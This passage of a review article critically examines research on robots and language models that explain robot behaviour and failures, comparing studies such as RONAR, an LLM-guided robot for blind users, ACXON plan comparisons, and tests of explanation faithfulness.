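Users can hardly choose locality any more. Each narration is about the present moment, and no mode restricts it to, for example, the arm or events in the kitchen. RONAR can condense a run's narrations into one paragraph afterwards, but the three modes don't apply to that summary. *What did the Robot do in my Absence?* suggests that this loss matters. In that study, 30 people had to find out what a robot had seen and done during 40 minutes without supervision. They were significantly more accurate with query-specific summaries than with generic summaries or raw data, though they took longer.

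Walker's example also shows that changing the mode can change the reported facts. In Info mode, two sofas are "situated far from the robot" and pose no immediate risk. In Debug mode, one sofa is 0.135 metres in front of the robot and the other is 0.128 metres to its left. At least one of these accounts is wrong. If the distances are right, the Alert narration should have focused on the sofas, but it mentions only the robot's destination, speed and turning. The Debug narration is also incomplete, with no figures for the head and most of the wrist.

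### How RONAR did in tests

The designers recorded 70 runs with 76 failures and compared RONAR with four alternatives. Two of these gave the raw sensor data straight to GPT-4o, once as a language model and once as a vision-language model, which also takes images. In the first user study, 24 participants rated narrations by each method from 1 to 5:

| Method | Natural | Informative | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
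| BLIP2, which captions the camera image | 3.25 | 1.69 | 1.81 |
| REFLECT, an earlier system for explaining robot failures | 2.13 | 2.94 | 2.81 |
| Raw data to a vision-language model | 3.38 | 4.06 | 3.75 |
| Raw data to a language model | 3.94 | 4.06 | 4.13 |
| RONAR | 4.19 | 4.56 | 4.50 |

RONAR came first on every scale, but its lead over a language model with no key events or summaries was modest. Newer models might narrow it further. More importantly, participants did not rate accuracy. They saw only one image with each narration, so they could not tell how far a joint had moved.

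In one of the paper's examples, a robot is opening a microwave and RONAR's narration reads "no other objects detected nearby, ensuring a clear path". REFLECT's account of the same moment includes two cabinets. RONAR's detector may have missed the cabinets, or its distance filter may have removed them, but neither would mean that the path was clear.

Human experts checked failure analyses generated automatically from RONAR's summaries against the known causes. RONAR was about 11% better than REFLECT at explaining failures, though REFLECT ran without its usual audio input, and 19% better than a version of itself that used only vision. In one case, the robot's arm had hit a chair outside the camera's view. Most participants in the user study thought the robot couldn't find the sink, while RONAR's narration mentioned the extended arm and the risk of an obstruction.

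The second user study tested whether narrations help people find failures. The same 24 participants watched four failed attempts to put a cup in the sink, each with a different interface: video, video with all the sensor readings, selected frames without narration, or the full RONAR display. RONAR gave the best results overall. Its clearest benefit was speed, since participants were about as accurate with plain video but took significantly longer. Adding all the sensor readings to the video did not make people more accurate, which fits the earlier finding that a longer message from a robot scout was no more useful than the verdict alone.

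However, the RONAR display contained both Alert and Info narrations, so the study can't show which level of detail helped. The display left out Debug mode. Neither study let people switch modes to suit themselves, which was the reason for having the modes.

Later work on robot failures has put more effort into evidence that people can check. *KITE* (Hosseinzadeh, Wong and Dayoub, 2026) also selects frames by optical flow, then gives them to a vision-language model along with simple overhead diagrams of where the objects are. This evidence raised an off-the-shelf model's accuracy at detecting simulated failures from 52% to 88%, but on real robots accuracy rose only from 83% to 84%. KITE's prompt requires the written account to cite frames and times, so a reader can look up the moment described. KITE has no equivalent of RONAR's modes. Walker's follow-up is for people reviewing a warehouse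 robot's failures. Its software highlights the relevant parts of the recording, and a language model only rewords text from templates.

### A guide robot with eight words

Someone walking behind a robot cannot pause to read 85 words the way someone reviewing a recording can. *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (Young, Lian and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of very short spoken messages on a four-legged guide robot for blind people. A detector supplies each obstacle's type, distance and direction, and the navigation planner can supply the route. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, turns this information into a message. Its instructions set a limit of eight words, and the software cuts off its output at 50 tokens.

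The 12 participants held a harness and followed the robot along a hallway with chairs and pedestrians. Two were blind or visually impaired, and the other ten wore eye masks. Each of them walked the route in both directions under three conditions, then rated their satisfaction with the explanations and their trust in the robot from 1 to 5:

| | Obstacles only | Obstacles and route | Obstacles and route, more often |
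|---|---|---|---|
| Camera frames per message | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Planned route supplied | No | Yes | Yes |
| Time between calls to the model | 3 s | 3 s | 2 s |
| Satisfaction | 3.30 | 3.74 | 3.26 |

Young and colleagues conclude that explanations are most effective when they cover both obstacles and route at a moderate frequency. Their results support only part of this. The clearest test of adding the route compares the first two conditions, which did not differ significantly after correction for multiple comparisons. Their prompts also differed slightly, since only the obstacles-only prompt included a reminder that users want to go around the objects. The only significant difference in overall satisfaction was between the two conditions that included the route. Trust followed a similar pattern, at 3.81 with the route and 3.49 with the route and more frequent messages, but this difference was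 also not significant after correction.

Trust and satisfaction were strongly correlated ($r=0.949$). This is weak evidence that better explanations cause trust, because the same people rated both on one questionnaire after each walk, and some of the trust questions were about communication.

### More context or more talk?

The three conditions varied how much information the model received but kept the eight-word limit. Adding the route therefore shouldn't have made messages longer, but it gave the model more to choose from, so a message might be about a turn instead of a chair. In CoBot, by contrast, the listener's setting changed how detailed the account was.

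The third condition changed how much people heard, because it called the model every two seconds instead of every three. If every call produced an eight-word message, the model would have produced 240 words per minute instead of 160. Hayamizu, DeFazio and colleagues (2026) assume a speaking rate of 2.5 words per second in *From Woofs to Words*. At that rate, eight words take 3.2 seconds, so the robot would have talked almost constantly. The drop in satisfaction may therefore have come from the extra speech rather than the extra camera frames, but the experiment can't separate the two effects because it changed both at once.

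Sighted participants found the frequent messages excessive, but the two blind or visually impaired participants did not report being overloaded. They also liked hearing about an obstacle twice, first from a distance and again when it was close. Two people are too few for a firm conclusion, but for a guide robot their reactions may be more informative than those of the ten sighted participants, who wore eye masks.

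Hayamizu and colleagues, who cite the original CoBot paper, varied how much their guide robot said. It either said nothing on the way, described the surroundings, or described them after first telling the user how long each possible route would take and how many doors it had. They recruited seven legally blind people, but the published averages are consistent with six sets of ratings. The language interface's average usefulness ratings were 4.33, 4.67 and 4.83 out of 5, in that order. With six people, the difference between the lowest and highest averages amounts to three rating points in total. Perceived safety was slightly lower with the fullest account (3.83 compared with 4.00), which is equivalent to one person rating it one point lower.

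### Instructions and hard limits

CoBot's segments and templates fixed the level of detail. RONAR's modes are instructions to a language model, which may not follow them, and RONAR's designers do not report how often it did.

The guide robot is instructed to keep its messages short, but its hard limit of 50 tokens is too loose to enforce this, since it allows more than 30 English words. Of the three sample messages in the paper, two have nine words, one more than the instruction allows, including "Clear path ahead. Chair left 1.7m away. Continue forward." Two also give distances in metres, although the prompt asks for "close, near, or far". The extra word hardly matters, but the metres might, because one visually impaired participant explained that exact distances were hard to picture while walking. Some sighted participants preferred exact distances.

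Kuribayashi, Uehara and colleagues (2025), in *WanderGuide*, had the model check its own work. Their wheeled guide robot describes museums and shopping malls at three levels that the user can choose:

| Level | Length | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed | 3–4 sentences, 120–240 characters | Overview, layout, signs, people, lighting, and words such as "beautiful" |
| Balanced | 2–3 sentences, 60–120 characters | Relevant details such as signs and layout |
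| Concise | 1–2 sentences, under 60 characters | Only what the user needs to navigate |

These levels came from a study with ten blind people in Tokyo, and the limits make more sense for Japanese than for English. Four participants enjoyed all the description they could get, three wanted somewhat less, and three wanted only what would help them decide where to go. Like RONAR's modes, each level combines a length with a type of content, so a user can't, for example, ask for a brief description of the lighting.

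After writing a description, WanderGuide's model checks it against the instructions and revises it. This takes extra time, and a concise description took four seconds on average. Kuribayashi and colleagues say that the results follow their complex instructions. But a model that misjudges a description's length the first time may do so again, whereas ordinary code could count the characters exactly.

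Code could also enforce much of the rest. RONAR's internal summary already separates the plain-English versions from the numbers, so in Info mode the program could pass on only the plain English. The guide robot's software could turn 1.7 metres into "near" before passing it to the model. Hayamizu and colleagues do something similar when users choose a destination. If the model's reply has the wrong format or names no valid location, the program replaces it with a fixed sentence offering help with nearby places.

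None of these measures ensures that a message is true, and language models are known to invent content. In the two conditions that included the route, the guide robot sometimes announced turns that weren't there. Young and colleagues mention these errors but don't report how many. The prompt contained the complete route as well as the next few metres, so the model may have mistaken a later turn for the next one. The detector also couldn't recognize walls or support beams, so a message that the path was clear could mean only that the detector had found nothing it could recognize. Some participants had minor collisions with walls or beams.

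The participants had no easy way to tell. Both visually impaired participants said they trusted the robot partly because its comments sounded definite, and one said that "it wasn't guessing".

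## Language models that phrase an explanation computed elsewhere

RONAR and the guide robots used a language model both to choose what to mention and to phrase it. Other researchers separate these jobs. A symbolic program, which works with explicit facts and rules, determines what is true and relevant, and the language model only makes the result readable. They hope to combine the reliability of templates with more natural English.

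### Comparing two plans

Suppose someone asks a robot for a drink, and the robot can bring either tea from the microwave or cola from the fridge. *Ontological Foundations for Contrastive Explanatory Narration of Robot Plans* (Olivares-Alarcos, Foix and colleagues, 2025) describes software for comparing the two plans, and a program called ACXON that explains how they differ. Both use an *ontology*, a formal vocabulary of kinds of things (such as plans, tasks and costs) and the relations between them. The robot stores each fact in three parts, for example "bringing tea / has cost / tea cost" and "tea cost / has value / 27".

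| Plan | Tasks | Cost | Expected time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bringing tea | 6 | 27 | 27 s |
| Bringing cola | 8 | 59 | 59 s |

Lower is better for all three qualities, so rules label the tea plan shorter, cheaper and faster. A further rule labels one plan better than another only if it is better on every quality. Under the published rule, the software would give no overall verdict if the tea plan were cheaper but slower, or if it were cheaper and faster but had the same number of tasks. Users can replace the rule with one that weighs the qualities against each other.

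ACXON has three levels of specificity, which determine how far it follows the links between facts:

- Level 1 covers direct relations between the two plans, such as "cheaper than".
- Level 2 adds each plan's tasks and qualities, and how they compare.
- Level 3 adds facts about those tasks and qualities, such as the cost figures and the order of the tasks.

Exact figures appear only at level 3, so a listener who only wants the two costs also gets the order of the tasks. ACXON then removes facts that the plans have in common. In tests on 30 pairs of plans, it used over 40% fewer facts at level 2 and over 70% fewer at level 3 than an older program that described each plan separately. The wording is still poor, and one sentence begins "'bringing tea' is better plan than and is cheaper plan than".

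### Handing the text to a language model

Olivares-Alarcos and a partly different team added a language model in *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models*. Their robot arm helps a person inspect 12 metal cases for solid-state drives. If the robot is unsure whether a case is damaged, it leaves the case to the person. The team recorded 18 runs with one person and defined the cost of a run as the number of times the robot was unsure.

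Their software also labels each run typical or atypical. For each quality, it finds the narrowest range containing at least 68% of the 18 values, which means 13 values. A run is typical only if all three of its qualities fall within these ranges. Each range can leave out five runs, so only three of the 18 would count as typical if each range left out different runs. A run can also be atypical because it went unusually well.

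ACXON writes a comparison of two runs, and gpt-oss:20b, a language model small enough for a single graphics card, rewrites it. Its instructions are to shorten the text, simplify the language and keep the meaning. In the published example, it reduces about 130 words to 47 and keeps every figure. In the shortened version, Plan X is typical, Plan Y is atypical, and Plan X is "cheaper, faster, shorter, and better than Plan Y", with a time of 28.20 against 40.35, 12 tasks against 18, and a cost of 0 against 3.

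Nothing in this is false, but a listener can't tell that a cost of 3 means the robot was unsure three times. ACXON's text doesn't include that definition, so the language model couldn't add it. The text also gives no unit for the times, so the model wrote "time units".

When a user asks for a shorter explanation, the model cuts it to 33 words. It keeps "cheaper, faster, and shorter", which the listener could work out from the figures, but drops the fact that Plan Y is atypical. The listener could at best guess this, because only Plan X is labelled "typical".

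### Shorter and easier, but is it correct?

The team compared ACXON's original text with the rewritten version for all 153 pairs of runs. They then generated the explanations again and asked for shorter ones:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words, ACXON | 28 | 742 | 1,789 |
| Words, rewritten | 19 | 105 | 132 |
| Words, after a request for a shorter version | 17 | 63 | 61 |
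| Readability, ACXON | 87.0 | 67.6 | 48.2 |
| Readability, rewritten | 86.3 | 80.7 | 84.6 |
| Similarity to ACXON's text, rewritten | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| Similarity to ACXON's text, after the request | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.71 |

Readability here is the Flesch Reading Ease score, on which higher is easier:

$$206.835-1.015\,\frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}}-84.6\,\frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}}$$

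The rewritten text was significantly shorter at every level and significantly easier to read at levels 2 and 3. Each run appears in 17 pairs, so the 153 comparisons are not independent and the statistical tests overstate the certainty of the results. But the difference between 1,789 words and 132 is clear without a test. The longer text takes 12 minutes to read aloud, and the shorter takes less than one.

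The evidence that the rewritten text is correct is much weaker. The team measured similarity by counting the words in each text, leaving out very common ones, and calculating

$$\frac{\mathbf a\cdot\mathbf b}{|\mathbf a||\mathbf b|}$$

where $\mathbf a$ and $\mathbf b$ are the two lists of counts. This ignores word order. "Plan Y is cheaper than Plan X" has a perfect similarity of 1 to "Plan X is cheaper than Plan Y", so the measure can't detect even a reversed verdict. It also penalizes an accurate paraphrase that uses different words.

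ACXON's level 3 texts contain 2.4 times as many words as its level 2 texts, but only 1.3 times as many after the language model rewrites them. When the model is asked for a shorter version, level 3 is slightly shorter than level 2, so a higher detail setting no longer produces a longer text. Much of ACXON's text is padding, such as "'Plan X' has cost 'Plan X cost'", but removing the padding from the published example shortened it by only about 64%, whereas the average cut at level 3 was 93%. The model almost certainly left out facts as well, which means that it partly determined the content, although the ontology was supposed to do that.

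In one case, the model listed almost all the differences instead of selecting among them. For pair 27 at level 3, ACXON produced 4,876 words with a readability score of −18.42. The model turned these into 941 words of bullet points, and the score fell to −147.33. With ordinary vocabulary, the formula gives such a low score only if sentences average around 200 words. The bullet points probably lacked full stops, in which case the score exaggerates how hard they were to read. Still, a robot would need about six minutes to speak them, which is too long for a comparison of two inspections. The next-lowest score was 56.44, so this was a rare failure, and the team advises users to check the output for their own tasks and adjust the prompt.

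The team acknowledges that a user study would be more informative, particularly about requests for changes. Without one, it isn't clear whether inspection workers would understand or want the explanations. Each explanation also took roughly 10 to 20 seconds to generate, which is slow for a conversation.

There is better evidence for leaving the search for reasons to a symbolic program. In *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions*, Love, Andriella and Alenyà (2025) explain the decisions of robots controlled by behaviour trees, which organise a robot's conditions and actions in a branching structure. Their symbolic method was much faster and, on average, more accurate than language models that produced the whole explanation from one large prompt. They concede that a chain of smaller prompts might do better. Terra and colleagues went further and used templates for the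 wording too.

### From a decision tree to an explanation

The inspection robot's runs came with tasks and costs that people had defined. A learned policy has no such description, so something has to supply one. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Your Agent*, use a decision tree, in three steps:

1. They train the tree to imitate the agent. The tree's mistakes can lead it into situations the agent would have avoided, so the training method adds those situations to the data, along with what the agent would do in them. This means that a log of past behaviour is not enough on its own.
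2. For the decision in question, they follow the tree from its first test to the action. The tests along this path form a list of conditions joined by "and".
3. A template turns the path into text, and a language model receives it with a description of the task and some examples.

The path covers a single decision, whereas Hayes and Shah's minimised formulas cover every state in which the robot takes a given action. The language model can suggest a purpose for the action, which those formulas did not give. In a simulated search and rescue mission, one agent explores every room before clearing any rubble, while another clears rubble as soon as it finds some. If the path tests only whether rooms have been explored, the model can infer that the agent is exploring and ignoring the rubble for now.

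The most revealing test used situations in which both agents would make the same move. Zhang and colleagues checked by hand whether GPT-4's explanations identified the right strategy, with 20 explanations for each figure:

| Information about the agent | Clears rubble first | Explores first |
|---|---|---|
| Decision path | 90% | 90% |
| Sample of its states and actions | 60% | 0% |
| None | 70% | 0% |

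Without the path, the model explained behavior as if any agent on a rescue mission would clear rubble. Its explanations were often right for the agent that did so and always wrong for the other. Including the path corrected this error but didn't always reveal the agent's destination. Only 35% of the path-based explanations for the exploring agent identified its specific goal.

In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested explanations on 29 people, who predicted an agent's next move before and after reading one. With path-based explanations, the odds of a correct prediction were about 4 times as high as with no explanation, 14 times as high as with explanations based on sample states and actions, and 18 times as high as with a template version of the same path. Taken at face value, these ratios imply that people predicted less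 accurately with either of the last two kinds than with no explanation.

The comparison with the template is a strong argument for using a language model, since both versions started from the same path. But it doesn't isolate the effect of wording, because the model also had information about the task and could add a likely goal.

Participants made far worse predictions with the explanations based on sample states than with the path-based ones, but liked both about equally. In interviews, some said an explanation didn't fit the agent's strategy but they still liked it as much or more. Participants also couldn't reliably spot invented content, so a language model's errors have to be caught before the explanation reaches the user.

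### Testing an explanation on the policy

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a decision tree can imitate a policy without sharing its reasons. A common check is fidelity, which *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) defines as the percentage of states in which the readable model and the original policy choose the same action. Fidelity evaluates the tree but not the sentences a language model writes about it. In *Translate Policy to Language*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) judge the sentences by whether they help people and language models predict the agent's decisions.

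Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, test individual claims in explanations of three policies trained to play Crafter, an open-world game in which players gather materials and make tools. One policy seeks diamonds, one hoards items and one avoids attacking monsters. Suppose a draft explanation includes the claim that the agent made a stone pickaxe to get iron. Their program can remove the iron from the game state and run the policy again. If the agent still makes the pickaxe, the program removes or rewrites the claim.

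To score an explanation, the same language model that wrote it derives five predictions from it, each consisting of a change to the game state and the action that should follow. The score is the share of predictions that match what the policy does. These are averages over 41 scenarios:

| Method | Faithfulness | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 0.14 | 0.99 |
| Language model with explanation tools | 0.17 | 0.99 |
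| The same, after the model reviews its own draft | 0.18 | 0.96 |
| The same, after testing claims on the policy | 0.46 | 0.97 |

Fluency was nearly perfect throughout, so it can't be used to judge whether an explanation is faithful. Asking the model to reconsider its draft barely helped. Testing claims helped a great deal, but the scoring also works by editing states, so it may favour explanations already tested with similar edits. The comparison also lacked a version that could query the policy as often without testing specific claims. No people took part in the evaluation. Testing increased token use from 14,900 to 38,700 per question.

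The results also depend on the test data. On familiar data about diabetes, credit and reoffending, the language model alone scored 0.74, slightly above the 0.70 for tested claims. It could often guess what a sensible classifier would do, just as GPT-4 guessed that a rescue agent would clear rubble. When Kim and colleagues removed each classifier's most important input and retrained it, the language model's score fell, while the score for tested claims stayed about the same.

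The inspection robot could use a simpler version of this check. Each number or comparison in a rewritten explanation should match a fact in the robot's memory, so a program could look each one up. That would catch a reversed verdict, which the similarity score can't. It would also catch the omission of Plan Y's label if someone specified which facts an explanation has to keep.

### Controllers that work from images

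These methods all need inputs made of named quantities. Zhang and colleagues' tree can't use images, and Kim and colleagues' method needs a state that a program can edit. A *vision-language-action model*, a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements, has no ready-made predicates such as "the bowl is on the plate".

Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States*, tried to recover predicates from inside one such model, OpenVLA. They trained probes, simple classifiers that predict from the network's internal numbers whether a statement is true. Accuracy was above 90% in most layers. However, people had to write the predicates and the simulator code that labelled them, and the data came only from successful attempts. Accuracy may also overstate how well the probes work. The researchers dropped statements that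 were true less than 1% of the time, but for one that was true 2% of the time, a probe that always answered "false" would be 98% accurate.

A language model could easily put these predicates into words, but a network may contain information without acting on it. *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (2026) raises this possibility about navigation failures. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) tests for it by replacing an object's name in the instruction, keeping everything else the same, and recomputing the robot's movements. If the movements don't change, the name isn't controlling them. An explanation built from probes could then name the right object but wrongly present it as the reason for the movements.

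Finding internal units that match named concepts doesn't solve this problem. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) reports a search for such units in π0.5, a model running on a physical robot. No unit passed the matching test when the researchers shuffled the labels. But for some kinds of concept, hundreds of random directions in the network also passed, so matching a named concept is poor evidence that a unit has a special role.

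Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Interpretability*, test influence directly by masking parts of the image and measuring the effect on the predicted action. This method needs no predicates, but it identifies only a region of the image. Someone or something still has to name what the robot was responding to in that region, which is the same difficulty Selvaraj had with his sofa.

Some driving models write out their reasons before they act. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) tested one such model on 200 examples before and after further training to improve its driving. The predicted path often improved even when the written reasoning stayed the same or got worse. They then trained a model to keep its observations, reasons and actions consistent, and it scored 4% and 18% higher on their faithfulness measure than models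 trained with two other methods. They point out that a consistent account can still be a rationalisation if the network chose the action in some other way. They also edited images to create rare situations and checked whether the model's reasons and driving changed accordingly. For example, if the model changes lanes because of a fallen tree, it should stay in its lane when the tree is removed from the image. This test is equivalent to removing the iron in Crafter, and it doesn't need predicates.

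An explanation is more reliably tied to a decision if the readable part of the system makes that decision. In *ConceptTree* (2026), a decision tree chooses a robot's next skill using concepts that a network has learned. The path through this tree is how the robot's skill is chosen, whereas Zhang and colleagues' tree only imitates an agent. Changing a concept and running the tree again shows which skill the robot would have chosen instead. A language model could put the path into words, but the explanation would repeat any mistake the network made in interpreting the image, because the path begins only after that step.
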